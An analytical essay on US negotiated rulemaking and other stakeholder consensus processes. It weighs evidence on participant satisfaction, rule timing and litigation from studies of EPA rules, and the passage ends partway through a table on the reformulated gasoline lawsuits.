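# Do stakeholder consensus processes produce durable agreements or only satisfied participants?

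## What is a stakeholder consensus process, and when is its agreement durable?

A stakeholder consensus process is a negotiation in which representatives of the interests affected by a decision seek a text they can all accept. Governments use such processes to write regulations, to settle disputes over dams and mines, and more recently to draw up rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence. Federal agencies in the United States have used one much-studied version, negotiated rulemaking, since 1983, and a statute sets its procedure.

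Negotiated rulemaking adds a stage to the ordinary way of making federal regulations. In conventional rulemaking, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. The Act does not specify how the agency should arrive at its proposal (Congressional Research Service, *Negotiated Rulemaking*, 2006), so an agency can write the whole draft before the affected parties have talked to each other. In a negotiated rulemaking, these parties first meet with the agency and try to write the draft together.

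Supporters expect rules negotiated by stakeholders to be more durable than rules an agency writes alone. Sceptics suspect that the meetings mostly leave participants feeling well treated. Deciding between these views requires knowing what the process commits the parties to, which is less than the word "agreement" suggests, and having a testable definition of durability.

### Harter's proposal and the statute

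Philip Harter, an administrative lawyer, worked out the procedure in *Negotiating Regulations* (1982), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on how they make decisions. He traced the delay and expense of rulemaking to its adversarial form. Each side argued its case to the agency, not to the other side, so each took an extreme position on everything, and the agency had to guess which points mattered most to whom.

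He gave an example of how the guess goes wrong. A company wants a lenient standard and plenty of time to meet it, while the people the rule would protect want a strict standard soon. An agency trying to give each side something might choose a lenient standard with a short deadline. Both sides might have preferred a strict standard with a long deadline, because the disruption of a rushed change can cost the company more than the lenient standard saves it. An agency probably can't learn this from the parties' briefs, but the parties can discover it by trading with each other.

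From this Harter concluded that negotiation could have two main benefits. It could cut the time and cost of making a rule, because the parties would agree among themselves on what facts they needed instead of commissioning research to fend off each other's arguments. And a rule that every affected interest had endorsed would have a legitimacy that other rules lacked. He made fun of the "hot tub" view, in which everyone disarms and honesty is enough to produce agreement. He thought negotiation would work best where no party could get its way alone, where about fifteen people or fewer could speak for everyone, where the dispute was not about fundamental values, and where the negotiators expected the agency to use what they produced. It also helped if a decision was coming anyway, because the background threat that someone else will write the rule if the talks fail gives the parties a reason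 to keep negotiating.

Harter based all this on analogies with lawsuit settlements, industry standards committees and environmental mediations, and he conceded that there was too little experience to predict success. The first federal test came a year later, when the Federal Aviation Administration negotiated limits on pilots' flight and rest time.

Congress passed the Negotiated Rulemaking Act in 1990 with a six-year expiry date and made it permanent in 1996. The findings printed with U.S. Congress' *The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1996* (1996) repeat much of Harter's case. According to them, negotiation "can increase the acceptability and improve the substance of rules" and so make the affected parties less likely to resist enforcement or go to court, and it "may" also save time. Congress therefore endorsed the procedure for its effects after the meetings end. Scholars have argued ever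 since over whether negotiated rules are quicker and less litigated. Agencies never used the procedure widely, and the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that it accounts for less than one-tenth of one per cent of all rules.

### From convening to court review

An agency considering a negotiation can hire a convener, an impartial person who finds out who has a stake in the rule, what issues concern them and whether they would bargain. The agency head then decides whether negotiating would serve the public interest. The Act requires the head to consider, among other things, whether a limited number of identifiable interests are at stake, whether a balanced committee would negotiate in good faith, and whether it is reasonably likely to reach consensus within a fixed time. That last consideration complicates every later evaluation because it can create a selection effect. If agencies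 choose the rules on which agreement looks likely, a good record for negotiated rules may be due entirely to the choice of cases and not to the procedure.

The agency then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, naming the interests it thinks the rule will affect and the people it proposes to represent them on the committee. Anyone who expects the rule to affect them significantly, and who thinks nobody on the list would speak for them, has at least 30 days to apply for a seat or nominate someone else. Applicants must show that they have authority to speak for others and commit in writing to take part in good faith. The committee normally has no more than 25 members, and at least one must be from the agency. Members pay their own expenses, though the agency may cover them for someone who cannot afford to attend and whose interest would not otherwise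 be adequately represented.

The agency decides who gets a seat, and anyone left out has little recourse. The Act bars courts from reviewing how an agency sets up a committee. ACUS's *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*, a guide to the statute, describes a suit over the membership of an Education Department committee. A trial court rejected the suit in 2004 because of that bar. The appeals court affirmed, but on the ground that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and one judge wrote separately that the bar should not have stopped them.

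The committee sets its own ground rules. A neutral facilitator, who helps the group agree but cannot impose a result, chairs the meetings and keeps the minutes. The agency nominates the facilitator, and the committee must approve the nominee by consensus. If the committee rejects every nominee, it chooses its own facilitator. Nobody who represents the agency on the substance of the rule may chair the meetings. The meetings are open to the public, but the personal notes of the members and facilitator are not subject to the freedom of information law. ACUS's *Negotiated Rulemaking and Other Options for Public Engagement* (2017) advises the agency to announce at the outset which of its positions are not negotiable.

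The most important ground rule is the meaning of "consensus". The U.S. Congress defined it as "unanimous concurrence among the interests represented", unless the committee agrees on a general but not unanimous concurrence or on some other definition. The statute does not specify how the committee must agree to adopt a weaker definition. In *Assessing Consensus*, an empirical study of the procedure, Coglianese (1997) interprets the statute as requiring unanimity for that step too, which would mean that no interest can lose its veto without consenting.

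Harter weighed arguments for and against requiring unanimity. In its favour, he imagined a public interest group facing three commercial interests. The group would be foolish to attend under majority voting, but a veto makes it safe to do so. A veto also forces a member with a complaint to decide whether it is serious enough to sink the whole deal, and often it is not. Against unanimity, he quoted a standards expert who compared it to "giving each party a loaded gun". One stubborn member can extract concessions that nobody else thinks fair, or reduce the text to the lowest common denominator. Harter favoured trying for unanimity, with fallbacks such as requiring a majority within each interest. Consensus means that nobody chose to block the text, whether or not anyone likes it.

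If the committee reaches consensus, it sends the agency a report containing the proposed rule. If it doesn't, it may report any points on which members did agree. In both cases, any member can attach a separate statement. The agency then normally publishes the agreed text as its own proposal, takes public comments, and issues a final rule.

The agency keeps the final decision and may change or drop the committee's text at any point. For this reason, Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, a history of negotiated rulemaking, call the procedure an add-on to conventional rulemaking. They recount a 1996 case in which companies that service student loans relied on an official's promise that the Education Department would follow the consensus unless it had compelling reasons not to. Judge Richard Posner ruled that the Negotiated Rulemaking Act did not make the promise enforceable. If it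 did, he reasoned, public comments would be pointless because the agency would already be committed. According to ACUS, Harter thought the decision narrow and wrong, but it fits the text of the statute.

Like the agency, the other parties are not bound by the agreement. A member may oppose the rule it helped write, and may sue over it. Courts then review the rule under the same standard as any other regulation, because the Act forbids them to give a negotiated rule greater deference.

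### Dialogues, mediations and codes

People use the word "consensus" for several procedures that commit their participants to quite different things.

A policy dialogue brings opponents together to find common positions, but no agency is obliged to take them up. In the National Coal Policy Project of the late 1970s, environmental groups and industry agreed on several hundred proposals about coal production. Coglianese notes that most of these proposals never became law.

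Mediation of a single dispute usually ends in a contract between the disputants. Harter describes one over a uranium mine in Colorado. Conservationists had sued over the mine's environmental impact statement, and the Homestake Mining Company expected to win but did not want the delay. In April 1981 eight conservation organisations promised not to sue. In return the company agreed to publish its research on water quality, study how to restore vegetation, put two of the conservationists' nominees on its citizens' advisory committee, run a compensation scheme for any proven loss of range and wildlife habitat, and do its best to keep enough water in a neighbouring creek. Unlike a rulemaking committee, the parties could carry out these terms themselves.

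Independent chairs write some codes after consulting everyone concerned, as happened with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such a code is not a consensus, even if hundreds of people commented on it. The participants advise the chairs but have no veto, so the finished text doesn't need anyone's consent. Companies decide afterwards whether to agree to it by signing.

### Seven tests of an agreement

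An agreement can be durable in several senses. It can pass one of the tests below and fail another, and each test needs its own kind of evidence.

| Test | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Agreement reached | The committee's report, the definition of consensus it used, and any separate statements by members |
| Adopted | The agreed text set beside the proposed rule and the final rule |
| Upheld | Court records showing who sued, over which provisions, and what the judges decided |
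| Carried out | Budgets, permits, staffing, official guidance, company procedures |
| Complied with | Inspections and monitoring data, preferably from someone other than the party under the obligation |
| Still in force | The history of amendments over several years, and the procedure behind each one |
| Purpose achieved | Measurements of the original problem, before and after, and an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement |

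The coal project clearly passed the first test and mostly failed the second. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on asbestos in schools got further. The Safe Buildings Alliance, which represented former makers of asbestos building products, sat on the negotiating committee but still sued, arguing that the rule would encourage needless removal of material. Other committee members, including the National Education Association and a group of state attorneys general, defended the rule in court. The judges upheld it in 1988 without mentioning the negotiation. An evaluation should record both the lawsuit and the ruling, because the rule would count as a failure if judged only by whether anyone sued and as a success if judged only by whether it survived. Coglianese, who used lawsuits as one of his main measures, warns that a court petition does not by itself show that the process failed.

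Carrying out an agreement is also easy to confuse with complying with it. In the mine case, setting up a compensation scheme would count as carrying out the terms. Compliance depends on whether the company paid when habitat was lost and whether it really tried to keep the creek supplied with water. Checking this requires claims records and a water gauge.

Agreements can also be undone over time. Late in the Obama administration, the Education Department used a negotiated rulemaking to produce a rule that would forgive the loans of students whose colleges had defrauded them. Under President Trump, The Regulatory Review reported, the department reopened the rule, convened new negotiations, failed to get consensus and issued its own proposal. A durable agreement can change, provided that it changes by a procedure its parties accepted. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this case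 meets that test, because the department did negotiate again, as Congress requires for rules of this kind, but then went ahead without agreement.

The last test goes beyond durability in the strict sense, but the other six alone would favor agreements at Harter's lowest common denominator, which require little of anyone and could pass easily.

The table omits participant satisfaction because it is not evidence for any of the seven. A survey or interview records how people rate the process or its result, often soon after the talks end. Harter spoke to lawyers on both sides of the mine dispute about five months after they had signed, and both preferred negotiation to litigation. Their answers are good evidence that they were satisfied but not evidence about the creek. People can also support a position privately and still withhold their consent. One member of the coal project thought a position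 was in the public interest but felt he should not endorse it publicly because it would hurt his constituents in the short run. People who feel fairly treated may well sue less and comply more, but that is a hypothesis about the third and fifth rows of the table, and only court records and inspections can test it.

Negotiations over rules for frontier AI involve similar parties. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tend to want predictable duties that are much the same everywhere and do not expose technical secrets to rivals. Regulators and legislators want information that they cannot easily get without the developers' help, and rules that companies will follow. Civil society groups usually press for binding duties and outside checks, though they disagree over whether catastrophic misuse, discrimination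 or jobs should come first. Harter warned that in this kind of bargaining, a party that controls the information bearing on a rule has far more power over the outcome, and in frontier AI that party is nearly always the developer.

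## What does participant satisfaction measure?

Members of negotiated rulemaking committees mostly speak well of the experience, and they rate it higher than participants in conventional rulemaking rate theirs. Scholars disagree about what these ratings are worth. Some hold that acceptance by the people closest to a rule should be one goal of rulemaking, so a procedure that produces more of it is better for that reason alone. Others reply that participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to a rule's quality or to how people who did not take part view it.

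### Interviews about eight negotiated rules

The main evidence on the American procedure comes from a two-phase study of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For the first phase, Kerwin and Langbein (1995), in *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency*, interviewed 101 participants in eight negotiations, on subjects including wood stoves, asbestos in schools and the form that accompanies hazardous waste shipments. The interviews took 60 to 90 minutes and consisted mostly of open questions. The sample included someone from each of the major interests on every committee.

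Kerwin and Langbein had hoped for about twenty interviews per rule but averaged thirteen, because many of the negotiations had ended years earlier and the participants were hard to trace. They got only six for the talks on injecting hazardous waste underground, the only one of the eight negotiations that ended without consensus. They dropped a ninth negotiation, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, because they could not find enough of the participants. EPA had abandoned that negotiation too. Very few of the interviews therefore came from failed talks, which probably makes the average ratings too high.

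Respondents rated the process and the rule on a scale from −5 (could not be worse) to +5 (could not be better). The process as a whole scored 2.1 on average. Seventy-nine per cent of respondents gave it a positive mark, and 78 per cent thought the benefits of taking part had outweighed the costs. But 95 per cent named something they disliked, most often the risk and uncertainty, particularly the risk of agreeing under pressure to a deal their own members might then disown. Environmental groups gave the lowest marks, though these were still slightly positive.

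The long delay before the interviews makes it unlikely that the ratings reflect only good feelings after a successful last meeting. But it also means that the ratings are not forecasts. By the time Kerwin and Langbein asked how well a rule could survive a legal challenge, the judges had already upheld the asbestos rule, and participants could have known that when they answered.

### The comparison with conventional rulemaking

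A score of 2.1 means little without a comparison. In the second phase, the researchers put the same questions to 51 participants in six conventional EPA rulemakings, including those on lead smelters, petroleum refineries and stormwater. They tried to match these rules to the negotiated ones by date, statute, subject, complexity, depth of disagreement and impact. They then compared the two groups' answers, rather than asking participants which procedure was better. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein 2000), a law review article by Langbein and the legal scholar Jody Freeman, gives the results of both phases.

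| Average rating, −5 to +5 | Conventional | Negotiated |
|---|---|---|
| The process overall | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Own experience of it | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Benefits of the rule to own organisation | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| Economic efficiency of the rule | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Quality of the scientific analysis | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Ability of others to comply | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Ability of the rule to survive a legal challenge | 1.9 | 3.3 |
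| EPA's ability to implement the rule | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Every difference in the table except the last is too large to attribute to chance. The overall gap of 1.8 points is substantial on an eleven-point scale. It grows to 2.5 when the researchers adjust for who the respondents worked for, how complicated the rule was and how much good they thought it did.

The plain difference of 1.8 is safer to rely on than the adjusted figure. Respondents tended to give complicated rules lower marks, and the negotiated rules were more complicated by the researchers' count of the issues and sides that people mentioned. Adjusting for complexity therefore widens the gap. But the two groups barely overlapped in complexity, so the adjusted figure depends on an assumption about how equally complex rules would have compared. It also rests on only fourteen rules.

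Even that number could reflect a selection effect, since EPA chose which rules to negotiate. Negotiators more often said that the issues concerned compliance and implementation, while people in conventional rulemakings more often mentioned how strict the standard should be and when it should take effect. People may find it more pleasant to argue about how to comply. Also, only the negotiated group included EPA staff. The adjustments account for such differences as far as the researchers could measure them, but they can't replace an experiment. Freeman and Langbein themselves recommend one in which agencies randomly assign rules to a procedure.

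In the same table, 77 per cent of the negotiators said that the benefits had exceeded the costs, but so did 70 per cent of participants in conventional rulemaking. A difference of that size could easily be chance, so the higher figure is weak evidence in favour of negotiation. People who take part in making a rule, by whatever procedure, generally think it was worth the trouble.

### Acceptance as a benefit in itself

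Freeman and Langbein call the higher ratings a "legitimacy benefit". They define legitimacy as a rule's acceptability to the people involved in developing it. They argue that this benefit matters at least as much as the cost of making a rule, the time taken or the number of lawsuits. They also argue that opponents of negotiation now have to explain why an agency should forgo it.

The interviews suggest that the negotiators were happy partly because they got what they wanted. A respondent who rated the rule's net benefit to their organisation five points higher tended to rate the process about one point higher. But the gap between the two procedures remained after the researchers allowed for this and for how efficient people thought the rule was, so the negotiators seem to have valued something besides the result.

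Freeman and Langbein think that participation itself pleased the negotiators. Two-thirds of the negotiators believed they had a moderate or major effect on the proposed rule, and the interviews suggest that they learned much more than people in conventional rulemakings did. Psychological research supports the idea. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, whose work the article draws on, found that people judge a procedure to be fair largely by whether it gives them a say. They think fair procedure matters most to those who lose, because it gives them a reason to stay committed to an organisation that decided against them. However, most of this research concerns courts and similar bodies, and the EPA interviews do not show which feature of the negotiations pleased people.

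This argument is reasonable, though narrower than it may sound. Freeman and Langbein concede that the benefit might extend no further than the committee and those close to it, and they do not claim that a rule is fully legitimate just because the people who wrote it approve of it.

### Effort, outsiders and bad policy

Coglianese (2002), in *Is Satisfaction Success?*, argues that researchers borrowed satisfaction as a measure from the study of private disputes, where it makes more sense. If a landlord and a tenant are both content with a mediated settlement, the mediator has mostly succeeded. Regulatory disputes are about public policy, which also affects people who take no part in the negotiations. A policy can therefore satisfy every participant and still be bad, and a survey of participants leaves out everyone else. Coglianese argues that researchers should evaluate the decisions directly,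 by how effective, efficient and fair they are.

He had also suggested, in an earlier essay that Freeman and Langbein quote, that negotiators may rate a rule highly because they put so much time into it. People tend to think well of things they have worked hard for, because otherwise they would have to admit that they wasted the work. Psychologists explain this as an attempt to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. If he is right, the high ratings are weak evidence of the rule's quality.

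Freeman and Langbein reply that participants in conventional rulemaking also put in effort but were less satisfied. However, their own figures suggest that negotiators put in more, so effort could still explain some of the difference in satisfaction. Negotiators reported spending 26 per cent of their available resources on the rule, compared with 14 per cent for conventional participants. Negotiators had also agreed to the deal, which may have made them more reluctant than conventional participants to criticize it.

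Other interview results, however, count against the effort explanation. Environmental groups gave the lowest ratings even though they devoted about half of their available resources to the talks, among the highest shares of any group. Some participants said that success came to matter more to them the longer and harder they worked, but commitment to the process had no detectable effect of its own on how people rated it overall. Effort may well explain part of the gap, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

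Freeman and Langbein's second answer is that the psychology doesn't matter. If a parent's reminders get a child to study, we need not ask why they work, unless they work only because the parent hits the child for refusing. Likewise, people who accept a rule have accepted it, whatever their reason. This argument holds when acceptance is the goal, but not when someone uses the ratings as evidence of anything else. If a negotiator praises a rule to justify a year of meetings, the praise doesn't help predict whether the rule will work.

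The researchers interviewed only participants in the two procedures, so their comparison is fair to both but doesn't measure what outsiders think of either. Freeman and Langbein knew of no study that had measured this. When the researchers asked whether anyone was missing who should have been there, 66 per cent of negotiators said no, but these were people who had themselves been included. Freeman and Langbein point out that some people may stay away because they are content with how others represent them, but it is equally possible that they never heard about the talks.

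Beierle and Cayford's *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (2001) offers better evidence on this point. They coded 239 published case studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions, about half of which used negotiation, mediation or some other search for consensus. The consensus cases did better than hearings, workshops and similar methods at resolving conflict, building trust and educating people, but only among those who took part. They did worse at consulting the wider public, and only 15 per cent of the negotiations and mediations made an effective effort to inform it. In 36 per cent of the 73 consensus cases that resolved the conflict among participants, it helped that some group was excluded or walked out, or that the participants avoided some issues. The true share could be higher, because the coders relied on what the original writers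 chose to report and the published cases lean somewhat towards successes.

One of their examples is EPA's negotiation over reformulated gasoline, a cleaner fuel for smoggy cities. This is almost certainly the negotiation Kerwin and Langbein list as "clean fuels", which supplied 20 of their 101 interviews. Oil companies, environmental groups and regulators who were used to fighting each other found a compromise that was arguably cheaper and more satisfactory to them than the likely alternative. But nobody had consulted the drivers who would have to pay for it. When the rule reached them, drivers at a hearing in Milwaukee were furious, and many saw the process as a rigged game among insiders. Interviewing committee members could not have revealed the drivers' anger.

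Outsiders' opinions can also affect whether an agreement takes effect. Near Rochester, New York, a task force of eleven stakeholders agreed on how to control the local deer population, with little input from anyone else, and the state adopted its recommendations. Opponents protested at the press conference and got a court injunction that delayed the plan. This is one local case, but it shows how an agreement can satisfy every participant and still meet immediate opposition.

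In answering the charge that a bad policy can please everyone, Freeman and Langbein concede more than they seem to notice. They say the researchers never claimed to show that negotiated rules were objectively better, only that participants thought so. The participants' view that their rules were more efficient is an opinion about their own work. Freeman and Langbein add that happier participants need not mean a worse deal for the public. That is true, but it means only that satisfaction is compatible with either outcome, which is Coglianese's point. They also acknowledge that no one on EPA's committees spoke for the ordinary consumer, unless one counts the agency, and they suggest adding an economist to do so. This proposal makes sense only if a committee can be satisfied with a rule that neglects the people outside it.

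### When participants grade the agreement

Many evaluations go beyond satisfaction and report on the quality of agreements, so it matters who rated that quality. Emerson, Orr and colleagues (2009), in *Environmental Conflict Resolution*, studied 52 American cases that ended between 2005 and 2007, in which a mediator or facilitator had helped people negotiate over issues such as pollution, off-road driving and the management of public land. About six months after the talks ended, they sent questionnaires to the participants and mediators, and 523 participants and 48 mediators replied. On average, 57 per cent of the participants in a case did not respond. This could make the results too favourable or too unfavourable, depending on whether disappointed participants were less or more likely to reply than satisfied ones.

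Their measure of quality combined seven ratings by participants, including how well they understood the terms and whether the agreement took account of their interests and dealt with the key issues. Two items come close to measuring durability: whether the agreement could be carried out in its current form, and whether the participants had built relationships strong enough to make it last. The seven ratings were very closely correlated, which one would expect if they all captured the real quality of an agreement, but also if people who liked the process gave high marks on every item.

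Emerson and colleagues correlated the score with mediators' ratings of whether the agreement could be implemented, whether it could adapt to unforeseen events, and whether it covered all the critical issues. On a scale where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one, the correlations were between 0.19 and 0.26, which Emerson and colleagues call unexpectedly low. At that level, one rating accounts for between 4 and 7 per cent of the variation in the other. Participants and mediators agreed much more closely on whether the parties had reached an agreement at all, with a correlation of 0.67.

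The low correlations somewhat overstate the disagreement. They compare a composite of seven ratings with single ratings on partly different subjects. The mediators' ratings also varied little, which makes a strong correlation hard to get. On whether the agreement could be implemented, every mediator who answered gave a rating above the midpoint, and the average was 8.9 out of 10.

The participants rated their confidence that the agreement could be carried out at only 6.1. They may have known more than the mediators about their own budgets and bosses. The mediators may have understood the text better, but they were also rating their own work. Only evidence of what happened afterwards could show which group was right. The two groups' ratings are not interchangeable, so an evaluation that reports "high-quality agreements" could reach a noticeably different verdict by asking different people.

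Another problem with using such scores to predict durability is that participants in the same case can rate the same agreement differently. Emerson and colleagues built a statistical model of what leads to a good agreement, in which the leading factors included how well the participants had engaged with each other and how good their information was. The model explained 33 per cent of the differences in quality ratings between participants in the same case, but only 1.3 per cent of the differences between cases. Emerson and colleagues attribute this to most of their measures coming from individual participants. But an agreement will either last or not, whichever participant liked it more, so explaining the differences within a case doesn't help predict durability. An agency that wants to know which kinds of negotiation produce lasting agreements needs to understand the differences between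 cases, and the model explains almost none of those differences.

Participants' answers are still somewhat informative. They gave 8.3 for understanding the terms and 6.8 for whether the agreement took account of their interests. They gave about 6 for whether it could be carried out and would last, and their lowest rating, 5.7, for whether it specified how to change it if things went wrong. People can evidently be happier with an agreement than they are confident in it, so an evaluator who has to rely on a survey would do better to ask about the agreement's prospects separately than to combine them with satisfaction in one score.

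### From satisfaction to implementation

There are decent reasons to expect satisfied participants to keep their agreements more often. Psychologists have found that people in courts and workplaces comply more readily with decisions they think were fairly made. The EPA negotiators were also more confident than participants in conventional rulemaking that others could comply with the rule. Freeman and Langbein suggest that this belief could be partly self-fulfilling, since a company that expects its competitors to follow a rule has less reason to break it, at least until it discovers a competitor doing so.

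When they wrote, they knew of no data on whether companies comply better with negotiated rules. They proposed comparing violation notices and penalties under negotiated and conventional rules, and between companies that took part in the negotiations and those that didn't. The interviews offer only weak evidence of what such a comparison might show. The question in the table that comes closest to what happens after adoption was about EPA's ability to implement the rule. Negotiators were only slightly more optimistic about this than participants in conventional rulemaking, and the difference was not statistically significant.

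Emerson and colleagues likewise left the agreements' practical results to later research. To link satisfaction to implementation, a researcher would have to compare the ratings from each case, taken soon after signing, with whether the parties had carried out the agreement several years later. Emerson and colleagues already had the ratings and had collected the written agreements from many of the 52 cases.

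## Are negotiated rules finished sooner and challenged less in court?

Negotiators may be satisfied with a rule that was late and ended up in court. The dates of federal rules and the lawsuits over them are public, so researchers can check both without asking anyone's opinion. Coglianese did so in a 1997 study and concluded that negotiation had saved EPA no appreciable time and had not reduced lawsuits. Harter disputed both findings. There are too few negotiated rules to settle the whole dispute, but enough to cast serious doubt on the large benefits that supporters had claimed.

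### Thirteen years of negotiated rules

Coglianese looked for every negotiated rulemaking that federal agencies announced between 1983 and the end of 1996, and found 67. Agencies had abandoned 13 of them before any consensus could develop, 19 were unfinished, and 35 had led to a final rule. These 35 took an average of 835 days from the notice announcing the negotiation to the publication of the final rule. The times ranged from 179 days for a Coast Guard rule on operating the drawbridges over the Chicago River to 2,528 days for an EPA rule protecting farmworkers from pesticides.

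To judge whether 835 days is fast, we have to compare it with the time agencies took to make similar rules in the ordinary way. He chose EPA because it had finished 12 negotiated rules, more than any other agency, and because supporters had based most of their claims on it. For the speed of EPA's rules in general, he relied on an earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong, who had timed 150 rules from the late 1980s, roughly the most substantial 15 per cent of the agency's output.

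Kerwin and Furlong had also timed four negotiated rules, which were finished eleven months sooner than the average rule. The Clinton administration cited this result when it urged agencies to negotiate more. Most of the difference disappeared when Coglianese added the other eight negotiated rules.

| EPA rules timed | Average days |
|---|---|
| Substantial rules of the late 1980s | 1,108 |
| The first four negotiated rules studied | 778 |
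| All 12 finished negotiated rules | 1,013 |
| Those 12 plus three unfinished ones, as if EPA had issued them at the end of 1996 | 1,129 |

Even the remaining gap of 95 days, or 2.8 years against 3.0, may not be a real saving. Kerwin and Furlong started the clock when a rule entered EPA's internal tracking system. Coglianese started it at the public notice, after the agency had done much of the work of deciding whether and how to negotiate. For the four rules that both studies timed, his average was 131 days shorter. The medians, which a few very slow rules cannot distort, slightly favor negotiation at 777 days against 872, but adding four months to the negotiated figure for the late start would reverse their order.

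### Harter's objections about time

Harter called the findings "meaningless", partly because of how the study measured time. He argued that counting from notices in the Federal Register made negotiation look slow, and cited Coast Guard and aviation rules that the agencies had already proposed before they decided to negotiate. This objection fails because the study counted from the notice announcing the negotiation, not from the earliest notice. His examples also could not have affected the comparison with conventional rules, because neither was an EPA rule.

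He had a stronger case for leaving out a rule on leaks from equipment in chemical plants. The committee held its last announced meeting in mid-1990. Congress then amended the Clean Air Act, and EPA made the committee's agreement part of a much larger rule that it did not issue until 1994. Coglianese conceded that the delay came from outside the talks. One could make a similar case for leaving out the farmworker rule, the slowest of all, because one party walked out and the committee never reached full consensus.

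Excluding the farmworker rule and counting the equipment rule's time only up to July 1990 lowers the average for the remaining 11 rules to about 750 days, which is 32 per cent below the figure for EPA's rules in general.

That calculation is too favorable to negotiation, though. New legislation delays conventional rules too, and the 1,108 days still include any such delays. Stopping at the last meeting also leaves out the time EPA needed to publish the proposal, take comments and write the final rule, which the other figures all include. As for the farmworker rule, an agency can't know in advance that somebody will walk out, so it has to allow for failed talks when it estimates how long negotiation will take. Negotiated rules may well be finished sooner when the talks succeed and nothing else delays them, but the record doesn't show that an agency can expect to save time by choosing to negotiate.

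In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) answered a later round of Harter's criticisms, which again included one about how he had measured time. He replied that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research. This seems right about the choice of which rules to count, because a comparison has to treat delays and failures the same way in both groups of rules.

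Calendar time also doesn't measure how much work a rule takes. A conventional rule can sit untouched for months while officials do other things, whereas a negotiation keeps its participants busy. In *Regulatory Negotiations and Other Rulemaking Processes*, Siegler describes one set of talks involving the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, where she was a lawyer. About twenty oil company executives joined long conference calls every two weeks for more than six months to agree on API's position.

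### How often parties sue

For years, members of Congress, officials and scholars repeated the claim that parties took 80 per cent of EPA's rules to court. The Clinton administration's review of government claimed that negotiation had cut this to 20 per cent. Coglianese traced the 80 per cent to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, found that it rested on a rough guess, and then counted the cases himself.

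| EPA rules | Share that parties challenged in court |
|---|---|
| All rules, 1987–1991 | 26% |
| Significant rules under two major statutes, 1980–1991 | 35% (77 of 220) |
| Major rules under the same statutes, 1983–1991 | 57% |
| Negotiated rules finished by the end of 1996 | 50% (6 of 12) |

"Significant" rules are those EPA lists in its twice-yearly agenda, which omits routine rules. "Major" rules are the most important of these, and most have an economic effect above $100 million a year. The two statutes are the Clean Air Act and the main law on hazardous waste.

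The 26 per cent is a poor benchmark for negotiated rules, because it includes many small rules that nobody would negotiate or bother to challenge. Four of the 12 negotiated rules were major. Parties ordinarily sued over 57 per cent of major rules and 30 per cent of other significant ones. At those rates, we would expect four or five lawsuits against the 12 rules, but there were six.

An excess of one or two challenges means very little. If the true rate for negotiated rules were 35 per cent, chance would still produce six or more challenges in 12 about one time in five. By the usual statistical standard, six out of 12 is compatible with any underlying rate between about 21 and 79 per cent. Coglianese therefore goes too far when he says that negotiation at EPA resulted in more lawsuits than one would otherwise expect. But the result is much stronger evidence against his opponents' view. If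 negotiation had brought the rate down to 20 per cent, the chance of six or more challenges would have been only about 2 per cent.

He also argues that selection effects make negotiation look better, because EPA avoided negotiating its broadest rules and chose ones that affected few parties and looked likely to end in agreement. Two rules that EPA ended up making conventionally support his argument. It decided against negotiating a rule on fuel additives because too few of the key parties supported the idea, and it abandoned talks on a nitrogen oxides rule. Parties later sued over both rules.

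However, another of EPA's criteria was whether the parties were likely to negotiate "as an alternative to litigation", which would select rules that someone was already prepared to fight in court. If EPA applied this criterion seriously, the negotiated rules may have started with a higher risk of a lawsuit than their size suggests, and six challenges could be an improvement. The study could compare rules mainly by size, which is only a rough guide to how angry people are about them.

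### The Grand Canyon

Harter told Congress in 1996 that no one had ever challenged in court a negotiated rule that the agency issued as agreed. If he was right, the lawsuits over negotiated rules arose because agencies departed from the agreements, not because negotiation failed.

Negotiators often promise not to sue as long as the final rule matches what they agreed, which gives some reason to expect fewer lawsuits. Every party except EPA made this promise in the 1986 agreement on wood stoves, and Coglianese found no lawsuit over that rule. But such a promise binds only the people who made it. Testing Harter's claim requires finding out who filed each lawsuit and whether the committee had agreed to the disputed provision.

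The first case is EPA's rule on haze over the Grand Canyon. In early 1991 EPA proposed that the Navajo Generating Station, a coal-fired power plant in northern Arizona, cut its sulphur emissions by 70 per cent, averaged over 30 days. The cut would have cost the plant's owners an estimated $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted a 90 per cent cut, averaged over three hours.

Neither side liked the proposal, so both had a reason to try negotiating with each other. After two months they settled on a 90 per cent cut averaged over a full year. The environmental groups got the larger reduction, and the owners got a much longer averaging period, which lets a plant make up for bad weeks with good ones. It was the kind of trade Harter had described in 1982. EPA revised its proposal to match, and President Bush attended a ceremony at the canyon to celebrate the rule.

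The Central Arizona Water Conservation District and four other irrigation districts then sued. They bought electricity from the plant, had taken no part in the talks, and expected their energy costs to rise. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1993.

The irrigation districts were challenging the substance of the deal that EPA had adopted. This counts against Harter's claim, although the rule is not one of the 12 in the study, because EPA held the talks after publishing a proposal and did not use the formal procedure for negotiated rulemaking. But if supporters count the case among negotiation's successes, as Senator Carl Levin did in 1996, they should count the lawsuit too.

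### Reformulated gasoline

The negotiation over reformulated gasoline, a cleaner fuel, ended in August 1991 with an agreement on principles for EPA to follow. EPA published the main rule in February 1994. Within ten days, the American Petroleum Institute, which had sat on the negotiating committee, and Texaco had both sued. Other companies later sued too, as did a trade association for tank-truck firms, which had no seat on the committee and no one representing it.

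| Disputed provision | Who objected | Was it in the agreement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing each refiner's baseline, the standard assigned to it from its own fuel | API and Texaco, in court | No | EPA agreed to release only part of the information |
| The baseline assigned to Fina | Fina, in court | No | EPA agreed to adjust it |
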